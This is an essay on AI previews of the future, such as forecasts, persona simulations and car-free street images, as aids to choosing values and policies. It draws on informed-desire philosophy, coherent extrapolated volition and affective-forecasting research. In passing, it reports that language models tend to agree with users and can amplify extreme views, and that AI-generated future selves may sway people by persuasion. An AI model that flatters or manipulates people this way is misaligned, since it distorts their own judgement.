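# AI simulations of the future as a guide to choosing values and policies

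## What does it mean to preview the results of a choice of values?

An AI preview of the future is a forecast, simulation or depiction, made with artificial intelligence, of what would follow from a choice. The people who face the choice see it before they decide. They may be choosing between policies, such as two transport plans, or between values, meaning what they care about for its own sake and how much of one good thing they would give up for another. The case for such previews is that people often back a policy, or commit themselves to an ideal, with only a vague idea of where it leads. If AI could show them, they might choose better while still deciding for themselves.

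*Design sketches* (February 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, includes two tools for previewing the future. With "ambient superforecasting", a user types in a question about the future, as into a search engine, and gets back probabilities as good as those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. With "scenario planning on tap", the user picks a course of action and explores a story of what would probably follow, along with the analysis behind it. Both tools are designs, which leaves open how well they would work. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveyed methods for exploring the future of AI and found none that predicts it reliably. Avin still thought the methods worth having, because they widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language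 for discussing which ones to seek or avoid. So a preview can be useful even if it isn't a reliable prediction, provided its viewers know not to treat it as one.

Suppose a town must decide whether to close its centre to cars. Some residents, such as parents of small children and tenants who live above the shops, care most about quiet and safety. Others, such as shopkeepers and people who drive in from the villages, care most about convenience and trade. They disagree partly about facts, because nobody knows whether the shops would lose business or whether the traffic would move to the next street. But even if they agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about how much lost trade a quiet street is worth.

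### Forecasts, simulated populations and vivid depictions

A forecast gives the likely consequences as probabilities or quantities. For the town, it might give a 70% chance that takings fall by less than 5% in the first year. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a working method that combines scenario planning with pooled predictions from a crowd of human forecasters. The work was a joint project of the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Forethought's sketch would in effect replace the crowd with an AI system.

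A simulated population is a set of artificial people whose behaviour or opinions stand in for those of real ones. The older way to make one is an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individual actors follow rules and interact while the modeller observes the overall result. In the town's model, each simulated shopper might drive in if parking is close, walk if home is near, and otherwise go to the retail park. The modeller removes the parking, runs the program and counts the shoppers who still come.

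The newer method uses a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which writes by making such predictions repeatedly. A persona prompt, placed before the question, describes the person the model should answer as, such as a 58-year-old baker whose customers mostly arrive by car. *Agora* (2026) presents a system that draws on interviews with real people to predict support for new policy proposals and give the reasons behind each stance. Users can alter a proposal and see how the predicted support changes. Some researchers also give these simulated people memories and a setting to act in, and call them generative agents. Some planners also run simulations on a city twin, a data-fed digital model of a real place.

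Agora's personas would give the town an idea of who would back the closure and why, but the town would need the agent-based model to see whether the bakery might survive it. A council that treated support for the closure as evidence of its effects could make a bad mistake, even if the personas worked well.

A vivid depiction makes a possible future concrete through images, stories or a conversation. In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to redraw well-known American streets without cars. People who saw the pictures supported a hypothetical transport bill more than people who read a text description. The Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, sells group sessions called "social simulations", in which participants watch a short film of a scenario, extend the story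 with generative AI, and write a journal entry as if they were living in it.

The three kinds can be combined, since an artist or an image generator can work from a forecast. But on its own, a picture of a sunny street with café tables does not show whether the tables are a likely result of the closure or just something that whoever ordered the picture hopes for.

### Beliefs, means and values

A preview might change what residents believe about the consequences of closing the centre, or which policy they back to get what they already want. It might also change what they want. These changes are easy to confuse because any of them can lead to the same vote.

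A numerical example shows the difference between them. Suppose a baker on the main street scores each option out of ten for quiet and for trade. She cares more about trade, so her overall score for an option is 0.3 × quiet + 0.7 × trade. She gives the open street 3 for quiet and 7 for trade, and she expects the closed street to score 8 and 4.

| The baker's position | Open to cars | Closed to cars |
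|---|---|---|
| Before any preview | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| A forecast raises her estimate of trade in a closed street from 4 to 6 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Her estimates stay as they were, but she comes to weigh quiet and trade equally | 5.0 | 6.0 |

At first she opposes the closure. The forecast makes her a supporter by changing her belief about takings, while her weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7. She wants the same things as before and now sees the closure as a better way to get them. She would also become a supporter if her weights moved to 0.5 each, but she would still expect the shop to suffer and would now think the quiet was worth it. Only this second case is a change of values. We can tell the two cases apart by holding the expected consequences fixed and asking whether she would still rank them as she used to.

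People can also change their means because a preview shows them an option that nobody had thought of. For example, the town could close its centre but let vans and early customers in until ten. If the baker expected this to score 7 for quiet and 6 for trade, her original weights would give it 6.3. She would then prefer it to the open street, even if she were still as pessimistic as before about full closure.

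In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the simplest case of a corrected belief. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Telling him where the diamond is would change his belief and his request, but not his desire for a diamond. Much of the appeal of previews comes from the thought that many people in political disagreements are similarly mistaken about how to get what they want.

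Sometimes it may be. Dubey said in an MIT Sloan article that perhaps people "just don't know how good it could be" to depend less on cars, which is a claim about mistaken beliefs. The experiments are partly consistent with that claim. In the second, participants who saw the photorealistic streets rated how much the bill would improve their own lives at 6.0 out of 10 on average, against 5.2 for those who read text. But such a rating mixes a prediction (what my street would be like) with a valuation (how much I would care), and Dubey and colleagues did not ask participants how they weighed quiet against convenience. Their results therefore show that support changed, but not which of the baker's two routes the participants took.

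Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, argues that a preview could not change people's values simply by telling them where those values will end up. The paper distinguishes "learning", coming to more accurate beliefs, from "becoming", changing what one values and how one decides. Suppose an AI system ran countless simulations of a person's wiser future selves and reported that, with enough reflection, this person would come to value maximising a certain crystalline structure. That report would be a value forecast, a prediction of what someone will value later or after reflection. The person who hears it learns a surprising fact but cares about crystals no more than before. In Torges's view, the change comes only from going through the process that produces it. There are also many ways to simulate a wiser self, and none is privileged, so the reports might conflict. Objective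 moral truths, if they exist, would not remove the difficulty, since someone who hears a moral truth still has to be moved by it.

This is a strong argument against treating a value forecast as an answer, but a weaker one against depictions. A resident who spends an hour in a convincing simulation of the quiet street has had an experience of a sort, and Torges thinks experience can change a person. An hour may not change them much, though. Torges has in mind engagement and practice on the timescale of a human life, and the first of the car-free street studies took participants about two minutes.

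A change of values isn't necessarily a fault in the procedure either. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists reflection, mutual justification and the transformation of preferences among the qualities that separate democratic deliberation from merely adding up preferences. On that view, a town meeting has partly failed if everyone leaves wanting exactly what they wanted before. The paper also warns that language models lean towards Western cultural values, and that their tendency to agree with users can amplify extreme views. Few would object if the baker's weights shifted because a neighbour explained what the traffic does to her asthmatic son, but there would be much less reason to respect the same vote if they shifted because a chatbot flattered the baker.

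### Why the question matters for AI

Anyone building a powerful AI system to act on people's behalf has to decide how much the system must know about what those people want. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ends of a range. At the ambitious end, the system learns people's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that, if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. At the narrow end, it learns the limited aims someone is pursuing now, such as fixing a bug without introducing new ones, or arranging an appointment for Tuesday that inconveniences nobody.

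The ambitious approach would give AI a full account of human values at the start. Christiano thinks this would be very hard, and that it is unclear how to do it even with unlimited computing power. People are uncertain and inconsistent about what they want, and the system would have to extend their preferences to radically unfamiliar questions, such as which kinds of creatures count. *What is narrow value learning?* adds that people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations nobody has met. If so, part of the account does not exist yet, and more data about present-day people will not supply it.

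The narrow approach may not be enough, because a sufficiently capable machine could make long-term plans far better than any human's, and sooner or later people will want to use them. The Arbital essay argues that limited help can achieve more than it seems. An AI system could keep people in effective control and gather resources for them without settling what the resources are for. It could also help them deliberate by catching errors they would themselves recognise, without any theory of their deepest values. Previews are another form of limited help. To show the baker what closure would do to her takings, an AI system needs a good model of shoppers and streets, but it can leave her to weigh the results. Forethought proposes a companion tool for this weighing, "reflection scaffolding", which would work like a Socratic coach and help people understand themselves better.

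The idea that a whole civilisation could settle its values gradually is called the long reflection. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has promoted it with Toby Ord, describes it in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* as a stable state of the world in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates the nature of the good life. He now treats it as one version of "viatopia", a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach something close to the best future open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep the options open. MacAskill argues against picking a final destination now because generation after generation felt sure what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants found the mistakes obvious.

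Estimates of how long this would take have fallen sharply because of AI. Torges recalls that in 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, but has the impression that thinkers in the field now seriously consider weeks or months. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that reflection with AI's help might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. If Torges is right about learning and becoming, previews could teach people the facts very quickly, but what they care about would still change at roughly the old pace.

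Some critics doubt that the world could avoid irreversible changes during even a short reflection. The economist Robin Hanson, in excerpts collected as *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, points out that small local choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war would. The reference entry *Long reflection* records another criticism, that making the world safe would already require irreversible decisions about space, global governance and cognitive enhancement, which are the decisions people meant to postpone. These objections weaken the case for a long pause much more than the case for previews, which need no pause. If the large choices are going to arrive before anyone has finished reflecting, help at the moment of choice becomes more valuable.

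In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once those systems are aligned and well tested. Humans would then have much less use for previews, except perhaps when deciding whether to hand over those decisions at all.

Yudkowsky's proposal also includes a preview of that kind, although it is much nearer the ambitious end. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. Because the programmers might have got the method wrong, Yudkowsky considered letting them look at the outcome before setting it irrevocably in motion, or appointing a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look and answer only yes or no. He was as uneasy about using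 this safeguard as about doing without it. If Americans of 1800 were shown the America of 2000, the abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. They would be judging an accurate picture of the future by the values of 1800.

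## Why would seeing the consequences help anyone choose what to value?

The argument for previews uses an old idea from moral philosophy, that people's desires are a better guide to what is good for them when they understand the things they desire. The argument has four steps.

1. What is good for a person depends on what they would want if they were fully and vividly informed.
2. People lack much of that information.
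3. Previews supply part of it.
4. So the choices people make after a preview deserve more weight than the choices they would have made without one.

The argument also assumes that the partial information a preview gives usually moves people towards the choice they would make if they knew everything. It needs this assumption because partial information can lead to a worse choice than none, as when a buyer learns that a house is cheap but not that it floods.

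Few philosophers dispute that people lack information. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible. People can also have no desire for something they would love, such as pineapple, because they have never tasted it. Peter Railton, quoted in Richard Chappell's *Ideal Decisions* (2005), observes that people who doubt whether something they want is really good for them typically feel they know too little about it, about themselves or about the world. People also tend to overestimate how strongly an event will affect their feelings.

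### The fully informed self

John Stuart Mill proposed that if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that one does more for the person's well-being. Sobel credits this test with inspiring the modern theories, whose supporters have included Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and John Harsanyi. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* discusses a broader family of views, "idealizing subjectivism", on which things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value them. Robert Noggle explains in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that part of the attraction is that it seems wrong to judge the success of someone's life by ends completely alien to their own. A theory based on people's actual desires would avoid this, but it would also count the doomed marriage as good for the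 woman. Adding full information corrects her mistake while still basing what is good for her on her own desires.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant facts, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Brandt thought that many desires and aversions are left over from conditioning, such as a chance association in childhood. Suppose a resident of the town with the car-free plan hates buses because other children once bullied him on one. Whenever he thinks of taking the bus, he pictures as vividly as he can what the buses and their passengers are actually like. Brandt would call his aversion irrational if it fades and rational if it survives, even if other people find it odd. Brandt allowed only facts and logic into the procedure, so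 nobody tells the man what he ought to want.

In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper objects that this is conditioning, not deliberation. Piper argues that Brandt has found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational desires from irrational ones. The man might lose his loathing through repetition alone, as people get used to a smell, and that would show little about whether he had a good reason for it. Watching a preview every evening could change someone's desires in the same way.

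Railton's version, in "Moral Realism" (1986), replaces the therapy with an adviser. The adviser to a person, A, is A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of A's constitution, history and surroundings. A's good is what A+ would want A to want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. The idealised Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton relies on what A+ would want for A, not what A+ would want for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, A may badly need a guidebook that A+ has no use for because he already knows everything in it.

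The adviser's answer still depends on how we put the question. In *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Chappell discusses a man, A, whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was. His adviser, A+, shares that desire. If we ask A+ what he would want if he found himself in A's condition, he would want to die, because he would have become stupider. But A has not lost any faculties. Chappell's preferred fix is to ask A+ to suppose that he is, and always has been, in A's condition.

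Chappell also worries about how information might change people's ultimate ends. Suppose learning all the facts about snails made people want to count blades of grass. Chappell thinks this desire would have no authority, because the facts would have caused it without giving any reason for it. Railton, when Chappell asked him, allowed that full information could change ultimate desires. If so, a preview might properly raise the weight the baker gives to quiet from 0.3 to 0.5, provided that full information would have had the same effect on her, but nobody could check whether it would.

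In 2005, David Enoch asked why people who think desires create value should want to improve those desires first. He compared desires to a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to check. Sobel replies that people need information for a different reason, to learn what their options would really be like. Someone tasting ice cream can cleanse the palate between flavours without believing that one flavour is objectively the best. Defenders of previews can give the same answer without committing themselves to objective values.

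### Can anyone be fully and vividly informed?

David Velleman, in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988), pointed out that there are many ways to represent the same facts vividly, and that they can affect desire differently. The baker might receive a forecast that closing the town centre would send 2,000 more cars a day past the primary school. It could come as a number, a map, a recording of the noise or a film of a child waiting to cross, and all of these could be accurate. If the map leaves her in favour of the closure and the film turns her against it, there is no single answer to what she would want if vividly informed. Showing her all four would not obviously help, because someone would still have to choose the order and how long she spends on each.

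Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach "unworkable" on other grounds. He disputed the idea that one idealised person could know and compare all the lives that the actual person might lead. If some knowledge comes only with experience, reports would not be enough, and the idealised person would apparently have to live the lives. Gwern's summary, *Against utilitarianism*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. A "serial" agent lives one life after another and remembers them all, but the earlier memories affect how it experiences later lives. Someone who remembers life in a modern city could not experience an Amish life as a person who has known nothing else would. An "amnesia" agent avoids this by forgetting each life before starting the next and recovering the memories at the end. The agent then has many verdicts, each formed within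 a different life, and no obvious standpoint from which to choose between them.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person might not accept the judgement of their fully informed self as authoritative. Zhuang makes a similar point with the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Full information might turn David into a music lover. But if he feels nothing for music now, it is unclear why his fully informed self's enthusiasm gives him a reason to go.

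Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, and that this requirement would rule out almost any moral theory. A judge who may make mistakes can manage with incomplete knowledge. Stephen Campbell, in a thesis that Gwern discusses, imagines the adviser comparing lives two at a time to produce an accurate but inexact ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, drops the requirement of full information. He defends only "informed" preferences, which people can actually form from accurate information and considered judgement, and he treats being informed as a matter of degree.

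These replies give a defender of previews most of what they need. The baker has to compare only two versions of one street, not every life open to her. But lowering the standard does not answer Velleman, since even a little information has to be presented in some form. It also leaves a problem of communication. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want someone to want is limited by what that self could reliably convey to them. If a way of life makes sense only to people who have spent decades in it, even a perfect adviser could not reasonably expect a newcomer to desire it after a ten-minute film.

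### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies much the same idea to everyone at once, by having an AI system act where humanity's better-informed wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposed three measures for judging the system's predictions of those wishes. "Spread" is the system's uncertainty about what someone would come to want, "muddle" is inconsistency among the wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as they are now. He also wanted disagreement to block action more easily than agreement could start it, so a strong, clear objection from a tenth of humanity might outweigh the majority's weak, muddled wish.

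Gwern notes that criticism of full-information theories may also apply to this proposal. If one person's informed selves can disagree about which life is best, agreement among billions of people looks even harder. A commenter on Gwern's summary points out that the proposal would ask people's idealised selves which ethical theory to use, and need not ask them to score how well each life goes. This may make disagreement less of a problem, since people's informed selves might all condemn torture even if they couldn't rank an Amish life against a city one.

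Under the proposal, the AI would act on its own prediction of what people would want if they were informed, and they might never see the information that would have led them to want it. With a preview, people see that information themselves, and they may turn out to want something that nobody predicted. A preview also leaves conflicts of interest to ordinary politics. Brandt's and Railton's accounts of a person's good would not resolve those conflicts, because each starts from the desires of one person. Even if the parents and the baker were all perfectly informed, the closure might still be good for the parents and bad for the baker.

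### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul has described choices about transformative experiences, where information seems not to help. Such an experience teaches people what it is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and also changes what they care about. A chapter Paul co-wrote gives the examples of becoming a parent, emigrating and going to war. The standard rule for rational choice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and pick the option with the highest total. On Paul's view, a woman deciding whether to have a child cannot fill in the values because she cannot properly imagine life as a mother. She also does not know whether to judge the outcomes by what she cares about now or by what she would care about as a mother, which may be different.

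*Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technology that would narrow the gap. A digital life model, which nobody has yet built, would first simulate the person's mind from data such as interviews and past decisions. It would place this simulated person in a model of her circumstances, including her home, relationship and realistic career options, together with general knowledge of how people's values change after certain experiences. A forecasting program would then run the two together, perhaps hundreds of times. In each run, events would change the simulated person, and her actions would change her surroundings. The woman would receive a set of possible lives, with an estimate of how likely each was and an account of how she would probably judge it while living it.

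Register and colleagues think a model that could write in the voice of a person's possible future self would help someone deciding whether to become a parent more than statistics, which describe the average parent, or the testimony of friends, who are different people. They concede that a simulation would not give her the experience itself. They also say it remains to be seen whether anyone can build such a model, because psychological complexity and changes of value are hard to model. They worry about privacy, cultural bias and improper influence on users' decisions.

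Register and colleagues' evidence for the simulated mind comes largely from studies in which AI systems predicted people's survey answers, personality scores or hypothetical medical preferences. It is much easier to predict what a woman will say this month than what she will care about after five years as a mother. Register and colleagues compare the models to weather forecasts, whose accuracy we judge over many days. But people become parents for the first time only once, so researchers would have to check the forecasts by pooling results from many users. Even if the model had an excellent record, the woman would still wonder whether she was an exception, which is the complaint about statistics that Register and colleagues set out to answer.

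Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI draws correct conclusions from whatever data it has, but still thinks it cannot make transformative choices rational, because the relevant data do not exist. The woman has no record of herself as a mother. The disagreement is over whether facts about other mothers, combined with facts about her as she is now, can substitute for that record. Villiger accepts that ordinary people can be rational when they rely on approximations, and parenthood has billions of precedents, so it seems too strong to say that no estimate could be good enough. His argument is more convincing for ways of life that nobody has tried.

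Better data would not settle whose values should count. Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, holds that what matters is how people feel about a life while they are leading it, not how they would have felt about it had they never led it. Register and colleagues describe a case that suggests otherwise: a man might correctly predict that he would be delighted with life in a cult once he had joined, but this would hardly oblige him to join. A digital life model could show him the values he has now and those he would have later, but he would have to decide between them himself.

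Many political choices are less drastic. Closing a street to cars seldom changes who someone is, and the baker can visit a town that has done it to see the results.

### When information does not settle the choice

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that hard choices are hard mainly because information is missing. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* reports her view that the options in such a choice are "on a par", meaning that neither is better overall, yet they lead to very different lives. Parity differs from equality, because if two jobs were exactly equal in value, an extra £500 a year would make one better, but someone torn between two careers will often find that £500 doesn't settle the choice. Similarly, a resident who considers the quiet street and the busy one on a par may not be swayed by learning that takings would fall by 4% instead of 5%.

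Science News also cites 2025 research that found people struggle most with decisions that set core values against each other, such as choosing between caring for ageing relatives and pursuing an ambitious career. This fits Chang's view but doesn't prove it, because people could find such conflicts painful even if one option were better.

In Chang's view, people in this position have to commit themselves to an option, and doing so affirms what kind of person they are. She is developing a chatbot to help, with exercises that take hours to complete. Users consider whether their choice is truly hard and how each option might turn out well or badly, and some may conclude that they should wait. Villiger also thinks AI can support people as they create new reasons by committing to an option, but he thinks it cannot discover that the option was better all along.

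Previews can still help in these cases, because people can be wrong about whether their options are on a par. A resident torn over the closure might no longer be torn if a reliable forecast showed that half the shops would shut. But people who are torn may also be easily swayed. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong (2025), participants who met an AI-generated future self for only one of their options shifted towards that option, perhaps more because they were persuaded than because they discovered something.

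### A weaker starting point

One could claim only that informed preferences are usually better evidence of what is good for a person than uninformed ones, not that a fully informed self determines what is good for them. Fumagalli, who holds a stronger view himself, describes an "evidential" account of this kind from Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson. On this account, if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it, their preferences reliably indicate what benefits them. The account needs no all-knowing adviser, and people who believe in objective values can accept it too.

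On this weaker basis, a choice made after a preview deserves extra weight to the extent that the preview corrected a mistake that mattered to the choice. If an accurate forecast raises the baker's estimate of trade and she comes to support the closure, we have good reason to prefer her new view to her old one. If a film changes how much she cares about quiet but not her estimates, we have much less reason, because she may have noticed something important or merely been swayed by the film. Velleman's objection suggests a partial check: giving her the same facts as figures, a map and a recording to see whether her preference holds. If it changes each time, the last format she saw should not decide the matter.

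The weaker argument also does not justify using an AI system's prediction of the baker's choice instead of asking her. Her preference is evidence because she has considered the options and is a fair judge of her own interests. A prediction that she would approve of the closure is only evidence of what her preference would be, and we should trust it no more than the system's record of predicting the choices of people who have seen what she would see justifies.

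## Do people mispredict how a future will feel, and do previews correct them?

The baker could correctly predict how closing the street would affect her takings and still be wrong about how she would feel a year later. Psychologists call a prediction of one's future feelings about an event an affective forecast. Many studies have found that people overestimate how strongly or how long events will affect their feelings, an error called impact bias. A preview that corrected this error could change the baker's vote without changing what she values.

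There is good evidence that people mispredict how a future will feel, although critics have shown that the usual way of measuring the error exaggerates its size. There is hardly any evidence that AI previews correct it. Researchers have found that talking with an AI-generated future self can change what people plan to do, but have not tested whether it improves people's predictions of how they will feel.

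### Why people get their feelings wrong

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson did much of the founding work on how people mispredict their feelings. In one experiment from *Immune neglect* (1998), written with colleagues, some participants read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Others read the whole article, answered questions about how well written it was and whether it had kept their attention, and then reported how they felt. They felt much less bad than the first group had predicted. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues calculated the gap as 0.95 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. They calculated gaps of about 0.7 for the studies of tenure decisions and of an election in *Immune neglect*.

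One proposed cause is focalism, the tendency to concentrate on the event and forget what else will be going on. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives the example of people who imagine winning the lottery and think of the freedom, but not of the tax or the relatives asking for money. Wilson and colleagues found in 2000 that college football fans overestimated how much a win or a defeat would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Students who first worked out how much time they would spend on classes, meals and friends in the days afterwards made less extreme forecasts, though these were still too extreme. The baker may similarly picture the street without cars and leave out her friends, her mortgage and her bad knee, which could easily matter more to her everyday mood.

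People also underestimate how well they will cope with bad events. Gilbert and Wilson named this immune neglect, by analogy with the body's defences against disease. Another proposed cause of misprediction is projection bias, the assumption that one's present state will last. If a delivery lorry wakes a resident at five and she fills in the council's survey that morning, she may expect to care just as much about quiet for years.

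A vivid preview might correct one of these errors and make another worse. A film of the car-free street could show a frightened shopkeeper that people still come to the shops, but it could also worsen focalism by fixing her attention on the street. A preview that dealt with coping might do better. Walsh and Ayton (2009) report that exercises that drew attention to adaptation reduced the impact bias when people imagined living in poor health. But in a grant summary on Grantome, Gilbert and his co-investigators describe attempts to improve forecasts by improving people's mental simulations as disappointing. Some failed, and others succeeded only in limited circumstances. This is a reason to doubt that AI will fix affective forecasts by giving people something better to imagine.

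### How much of the error comes from the question?

In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. After the event, they ask the same people how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that many people misunderstand the first question. Someone who has just imagined their candidate losing an election may take it to mean "how happy will you feel about the result?" The researchers then compare that answer with the person's mood on a day when the person may not be thinking about politics.

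To test this, they surveyed students three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election and again one to three days after it, and analysed the answers of 394 who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain. Before the election, McCain's supporters predicted that an Obama victory would leave them at about 3 on a nine-point happiness scale, whether the question was about their happiness in general or their happiness about the result. After Obama won, those asked about their general happiness were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations, while those asked about his victory were about as unhappy as they had predicted. Across both candidates' supporters, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 when the later question was about the result and only 0.30 when it was about happiness in general.

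Levine and colleagues then asked another group of students how they had understood the forecasting question. Among those who had predicted their happiness in general, 75% said they thought the question was about how they would feel when the election came to mind. In an experiment on exam grades, the researchers added two questions that made the difference clear. With the usual wording, students predicted that a disappointing grade would leave them at 4.33 out of 9 for happiness in general. With the extra questions, they predicted 5.14, and their forecasts became more accurate.

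The same paper pools 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated the intensity of their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations. The average overestimate was 0.80 in studies where people reported their general feelings after a delay, and almost exactly zero where they reported their feelings about the event itself right after it happened.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the critics had left out studies that contradicted them, classified studies badly, lumped together conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some of the results. After making their own corrections, they calculated an overestimate of 0.50 for the group that had averaged zero, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that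 questions about general feelings after a delay produced the largest overestimates even with these changes.

Levine and colleagues also ran a new version of the experiment about the child's death. On a nine-point scale of how bad they would feel, forecasters predicted 4.92. People who had just finished the article reported 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered Gilbert's questions about the writing reported 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video reported 2.93. Forecasters were nearly right about how they would feel when they finished the article, but they greatly overestimated how bad they would feel two minutes later. Levine and colleagues can take this as evidence that people foresee the peak of a feeling, but it also supports Gilbert and Wilson's older claim that people do not foresee how quickly feelings pass.

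Later research mostly fits a compromise in which people are fairly good at predicting how intensely they will feel about an event while thinking about it, but worse at predicting how often they will think about it or how long the feeling will last. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (2019) tested a model that separates intensity, frequency and mood, using 643 students awaiting exam grades and 706 Americans after the 2016 election, and found that people predicted intensity more accurately than the other two. PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* reports that most voters made that error again in 2020. But the findings are still inconsistent. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) cites some studies in which people underestimated their feelings and others in which they predicted them accurately.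 *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) also points out that several of the studies concern rare, clear-cut events such as elections. Their results may not apply to more gradual changes, such as a street becoming quieter.

Predicting how intensely something will make us feel may be enough for some decisions. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) studied people choosing colleges, presidential candidates, hospital training programmes and whether to travel as Covid-19 declined. These people said they relied more on how intensely they expected to feel than on how often or for how long, and they also predicted intensity best. Medical students who predicted it more accurately were more satisfied with their training programmes several months later, though other differences between the students might explain this correlation.

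The baker's decision is different because she would live with the street every day. She can probably imagine quite well how she would feel looking at an empty shop on the first Monday. She is less likely to know how often she would still think about the closure two years later. Reading that shopkeepers in similar towns had mostly stopped thinking about it by then might help her more than watching a beautiful film of the street.

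### Learning from people who have been there

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested a way to correct predictions without relying on imagination. In their first experiment, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Some based their prediction on his photograph and a profile, which according to Time included details such as his age, height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only how another woman had rated a date with the same man, on a scale from 1 to 100. All the women saw the remaining information before the date, so the two groups differed only in what they knew when they made their predictions.

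In the dating experiment, women who predicted from a stranger's rating made about half as much error as those who used a photograph and profile, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would react to an evaluation by their peers, and they too were more accurate when they used a stranger's report. Yet three-quarters of the women in the dating experiment thought that the photograph and profile would have given them the better forecast.

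The dating experiment was small, and its design may have inflated the result. All the women had seen the other woman's rating by the time they met the man, so the rating may have influenced how much they enjoyed the date. If it did, the experiment would overstate how accurate forecasts based on the rating are. The method also depends on people reacting alike. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) notes that another person's report helps little where reactions vary widely. A baker in another town that closed its centre to cars would be a good guide for our baker if both depend on customers who drive in, but a tenant who lives above the shops and doesn't own a car would be a poor one.

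No one can give a first-hand report of some futures, such as living with advanced dementia. In a randomised trial published in the *BMJ* in 2009, Angelo Volandes and colleagues tested whether seeing a video of the condition changed what care people would want if they developed it. All 200 participants were at least 65 and heard a spoken description of advanced dementia, and 94 of them also watched a two-minute video of a woman who had it. Of those who heard only the description, 64% said they would want comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms and not to prolong life, compared with 86% of those who also saw the video.

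Preferences formed after the video were also more stable. When the researchers interviewed most of the participants again six weeks later, 29% of those who had only heard the description had changed their minds, compared with 6% of those who had seen the video. If the video had only shocked people, many of them would probably have returned to their earlier views as the shock wore off.

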